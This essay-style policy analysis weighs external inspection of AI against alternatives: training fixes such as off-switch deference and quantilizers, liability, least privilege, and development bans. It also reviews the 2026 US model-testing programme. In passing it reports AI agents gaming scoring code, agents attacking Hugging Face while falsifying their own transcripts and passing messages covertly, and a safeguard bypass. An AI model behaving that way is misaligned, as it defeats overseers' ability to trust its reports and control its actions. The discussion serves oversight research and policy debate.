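Of these remedies, only assigning verifiers comes close to removing the problem it addresses, the client's power to choose a lenient one. The others only make gaming slower, more expensive or easier to detect. No check on AI is perfect, so these limits are not a decisive objection to external oversight. Developers' own tests are also proxies, and the people who run them work for the company that wants to release the model.

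An outside check is useful if it catches some of what the developer misses. Suppose a developer's tests miss 20 percent of serious faults and an outsider's miss 40 percent. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only 8 percent of faults escape both, even though the outsider's tests are worse. An outsider that copies the developer's tests catches no additional faults. Outside verifiers should therefore use different methods from the developer and from one another, even if that makes their results harder to compare.

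The objection is more damaging to certification. Investors relied on AAA ratings to buy securities they might otherwise have avoided, so a misleading check can be worse than none. The same could happen if a verifier's approval led customers to trust a dangerous model, or protected its developer from lawsuits. Fathom describes "legal clarity" as a benefit of volunteering for verification. A government that makes verification compulsory doesn't need to offer that incentive, and withholding it would leave developers with a reason to look for faults the verifier missed.

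Oversight can therefore work despite Goodhart's law, but its designers have to assume that developers and auditors will respond to whatever it measures. Even if the system is well designed, rare catastrophes give regulators few outcomes to check its accuracy against. They should give a clean report on these risks less weight than they would in aviation, where the rules have been tested against decades of crashes and near misses.

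## Whether other responses would be better

Someone can accept that misspecified objectives are dangerous, and that developers will not correct all of them, and still think outside inspection is the wrong remedy. Critics have proposed better training methods, liability for harm, stronger defences around AI systems, and limits on building them at all. Each would address faulty objectives differently, and some would avoid certain drawbacks of inspection.

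### Repairing the objective

Ordinary repairs to tests and rewards can help a lot. When Thaman protected the scoring code, most of the gaming disappeared. But developers can repair only the faults they know about, so some researchers want systems that behave safely even when the objective is wrong.

Stuart Russell's own research programme aims to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence of it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, shows why such a machine might let a person stop it. Suppose a machine is considering a new schedule for a hospital, and estimates an 80 percent chance that the schedule is worth 10 to the staff and patients and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Imposing the schedule has an expected value of 4. Proposing it to a manager who can tell whether it is good,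 and will block it if it is not, has an expected value of 8. The machine therefore has a reason to defer even if nobody has told it to.

This result depends on how sure the machine is and how reliable the manager is. If the manager makes the wrong decision more than a third of the time, the machine does better by going ahead alone. If the machine is 99 percent sure that the schedule is good, deferring is worthwhile only if the manager is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. A machine that is confident and mistaken therefore has little reason to defer. It could end up that way by misreading people, for instance by assuming that they want whatever they click on. The misspecification would then be in the machine's assumptions about people instead of in a fixed reward. Ryan Carey made a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

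Another approach is to optimise less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that considers the actions a person might plausibly take and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of them. If that fraction is 1 percent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be if a person did the work. If people cause a serious accident once in a million tasks, the system causes one at most once in 10,000. This guarantee holds however bad the proxy is. But a company that ran a million tasks a day could still have up to 100 accidents a day. The system would also get lower scores than a competitor's that optimised fully, which would put its developer at a disadvantage.

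Stiennon (2026), in *Algorithms Used to Align AIs With Their Human Principals Don't Work 100%*, doubts that researchers will fix these methods in time. He used to work on OpenAI's technical staff, but this is one person's forecast. Even if he is too pessimistic, a safer method helps only if developers use it, and customers can't easily tell whether they do. An inspector could check whether a developer had adopted a known fix, though not fix the objective itself. Russell asked the Senate for both his research programme and regulation, so he evidently doesn't think the programme can replace regulation.

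### Making developers pay for harm

Liability would let developers choose their own methods but make them pay when their systems cause damage. A court would not have to decide in advance what a system should optimise or find the flaw in its reward. Developers could not avoid paying by passing a badly designed test, because liability would depend on the harm done. Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes, which is the problem liability addresses.

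Liability works best when victims can trace the harm. If a fault does $10 million of damage each time but victims can prove the cause in only one of 20 cases, a court would have to award $200 million in that case to give the developer the right incentive. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicts that litigants and insurers will ask which system acted, on whose authority, and whether its logs allow anyone to reconstruct the events. The firm thinks most organisations could not answer these questions with confidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which would make a plaintiff's task harder. Slightly flattering advice to millions of people might never produce a lawsuit, because no single user could show much damage.

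Liability also does little to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns, such as a $10 trillion catastrophe caused by a company worth $100 billion. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. If one break-in in 1,000 led to a $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would be $9.9 billion per break-in, which is the $9.9 trillion the company could never pay divided by 1,000. If only one in 100,000 did, the extra damages should be $99 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a court would have to guess.

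A government could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has more reason to be strict than a verifier whose client is paying for a favourable report. But the insurer would need to see training records and incident reports to set a sensible price, which would make it an outside inspector. And no private insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. Liability and insurance therefore seem well suited to broken software and ordinary security breaches, but not to the irreversible harm that worries most supporters of oversight.

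### Defences around the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy focuses too much on the model. They argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model alone, because the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who uses it and how. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of these criticisms compelling but does not try to settle the dispute.

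In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the capacity of institutions to withstand and recover from harm. They also list ways to control an AI system without perfecting its goals, including automatic cut-offs, formal proofs about software, and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. These controls limit what a system can do in pursuit of a misspecified objective. For example, a coding agent without permission to edit its tests can't cheat by changing them, even if its reward encouraged it to.

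They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that programs for finding security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. These programs were free to everyone, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. They argue that restrictions on AI would be less effective because openly available models are at most months behind the best ones. They recommend helping hospitals, schools and power grids to find their weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the danger came from AI.

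Most of the essay concerns misuse, and part of its reasoning does not apply to misspecification. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts someone who is not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal abuses. When a developer's own agents attack another company because of how the developer trained or tested them, the developer is directly responsible. Better defences at Hugging Face or better isolation at OpenAI might have stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents, but controls on customers' use of AI could not have, since most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had never released.

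AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. Whether it is enough depends largely on how capable AI systems become. Least privilege works while the people setting the permissions can foresee how a system might abuse them, but the agents in July had already found a way to exchange messages through a store of software packages. Resilience also does little about harm that requires no break-in, such as bad advice that users like.

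The two camps disagree less about inspection than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor include auditing in their list of controls. Their 2026 essay counts transparency and auditing requirements among the policies that both sides support, and places voluntary testing before release low on the scale of extraordinary measures. They had earlier warned against "drastic interventions" that would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In the same passage they call for reducing uncertainty to be a first-rate policy goal, and inspection is one way to do that.

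The objection that governments should wait for evidence of harm is reasonable against costly restrictions, but much weaker against audits and incident reports, which would supply some of the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how members of Congress opposed a California AI bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The Institute for Law & AI adds that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee the most transformative systems, so they cannot wait to start until the danger is obvious.

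### Limits on building

Other critics think inspection is too weak. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* mentions one response to the July attack, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". A ban would not fix the faults in current objectives, but it would prevent anyone from optimising them hard enough to cause a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a milder proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly if they lost control of them. This would allow development to continue, but it would help only if somebody noticed the problem while the switch still worked.

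Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that such limits would be hard to maintain. Controls on nuclear weapons have relied on the scarcity of enriched uranium and still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, whose basic techniques are widely known. They expect that a government trying to prevent the spread of dangerous abilities would end up licensing each release and restricting open models. They ask supporters of such limits to specify where they would stop.

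The objection is stronger against limits on access to existing abilities than against a limit on the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips. Supporters of a ban could accept that rivals would catch up with today's models and still try to stop everyone from going much further. A ban would require inspectors and agreement among countries that distrust one another, and it would mean losing any benefits the forbidden systems might have brought. Audits would sacrifice much less if the danger is small, but they would offer much less protection than a ban if Cohen and colleagues are right that some systems cannot be safely tested.

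### The American testing programme

The US government's 2026 testing programme shows how oversight can go wrong in practice. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. By then, the center had completed more than 40 assessments.

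On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the government had considered 90 days.

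The administration's reason was national security. The order describes AI as a source of strength that also creates new security concerns, and promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". Mondaq attributes the change of policy to models such as Claude Mythos that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. The programme therefore concerned what models can do, not what training has taught them to pursue. It could miss a model with a badly misspecified objective but would cover a well-behaved model with strong cyber skills.

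The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the government used a different power, issuing an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, according to the statement, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the same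 standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued later that month that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he cited the action against Fable and an apparent government request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials with no safety standard to apply would refuse every request for a general release.

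Ball's essay includes a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests a connection with the company but does not describe it. OpenAI stood to gain from fewer restrictions. But people without that connection made the same charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, also called the programme a "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Ball does not oppose oversight in general. He considers the government's security concerns legitimate and says the industry would prefer clear rules.

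The evidence supports part of Ball's charge. The directive against Fable was compulsory, and Anthropic says it came without a detailed explanation, even though the company had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the government. But officials did not finish the voluntary framework until August, so the government cannot have used it to restrict models in June. The government may also have had evidence that it did not share. The freeze Ball feared did not last. GPT-5.6 Sol later became publicly available, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra in September.

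### Capture and compliance costs

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. In August, the administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. More than two dozen groups, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, warned that this could entrench the largest developers (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

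The advantage to large companies is plausible, but nobody has measured it. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), citing Axios, reports that open-source models are exempt from the review. If so, their developers escape the delay, and the disadvantage falls mainly on smaller companies with closed models. Hatheway had made the opposite criticism in May, objecting that companies would help to design a review of their own products and that the review need not lead to any consequences. Both criticisms are hard to answer because secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the standards are too strict or too lenient.

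Compliance can also favour large companies because much of its cost is the same whatever a company's size. The available cost figures vary widely. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI models, besides the investigators' time. The government's testing center has a budget of $10 million a year. If it had spent all of that for two years on 40 assessments, each would have cost about $500,000, not counting the developers' time. Embedded evaluation is much more expensive, and Anthropic's planned spending on it comes to at least $200 million a year.

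An expense of $200 million would be 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 40 percent for one with $500 million, the level at which the Illinois audit requirement begins. A law that required embedded evaluators at every company would therefore protect the largest developers from competition, while a $500,000 assessment would cost the smaller company only 0.1 percent of its revenue. None of these figures is the cost of complying with an audit law, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Still, the figures suggest that cost is a good reason to limit the most intensive oversight to the largest developers, but not to reject oversight altogether.

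### Delay and foreign rivals

Ball argues that delay is expensive because developers recover much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors match it. He gives no figures, but if a model would earn $2 billion a month for six months before a rival matched it, losing the first month to a review would cost the developer $2 billion. If the review also delayed the rival by a month, the developer would still get its six months and would mostly receive the same money later. The cost is therefore highest when some competitors escape the review, as foreign developers and makers of open models might.

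He also argues that delay can reduce safety, because developers learn from wide use how to make safeguards less restrictive without weakening them. This is probably true of safeguards that block harmless requests, but less true of a model that games its tasks in ways users don't notice.

The Blaze objects that a 30-day wait gives China time to steal American technology and catch up. Delaying a model's release does not by itself stop a company from developing the next one. But the same article reports that the companies' own employees face limits on using a model during the review, which could slow research if they rely on it. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor think that early testing, done well, could give defenders time to prepare for new abilities. A month's delay seems worthwhile if the government uses it to find and fix serious flaws, but wasteful if the model just sits in a queue.

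### Misuse by the government

A government that can hold back a model can use that power for other ends. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. A federal judge called the blacklisting "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reported. There is no evidence that the directive against Fable was also retaliation, and it came when relations seemed to be improving. But without a published standard, Anthropic could not show that the government had treated it differently from its competitors.

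Political control can also weaken the testing itself. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the testing center, by then renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials will alter or suppress findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money to the center, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

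Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House also wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. An independent second tester can find problems that the first one missed or would prefer not to publish. Making the British institute wait gives up some of that protection.

Most of these dangers come from the power to stop a release, especially when officials use it without public standards. The Illinois audit gives the state no such power, so it delays nothing and offers little opportunity for political retaliation, but it also could not stop a dangerous model. A government that wants this power could publish the standard and keep only the test questions secret, set a deadline after which the developer may go ahead, and let the developer appeal to a court. The coalition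 accepts in its letter that parts of the framework may have to stay confidential, so the government could publish the rest without revealing how it tests for cyberattacks.
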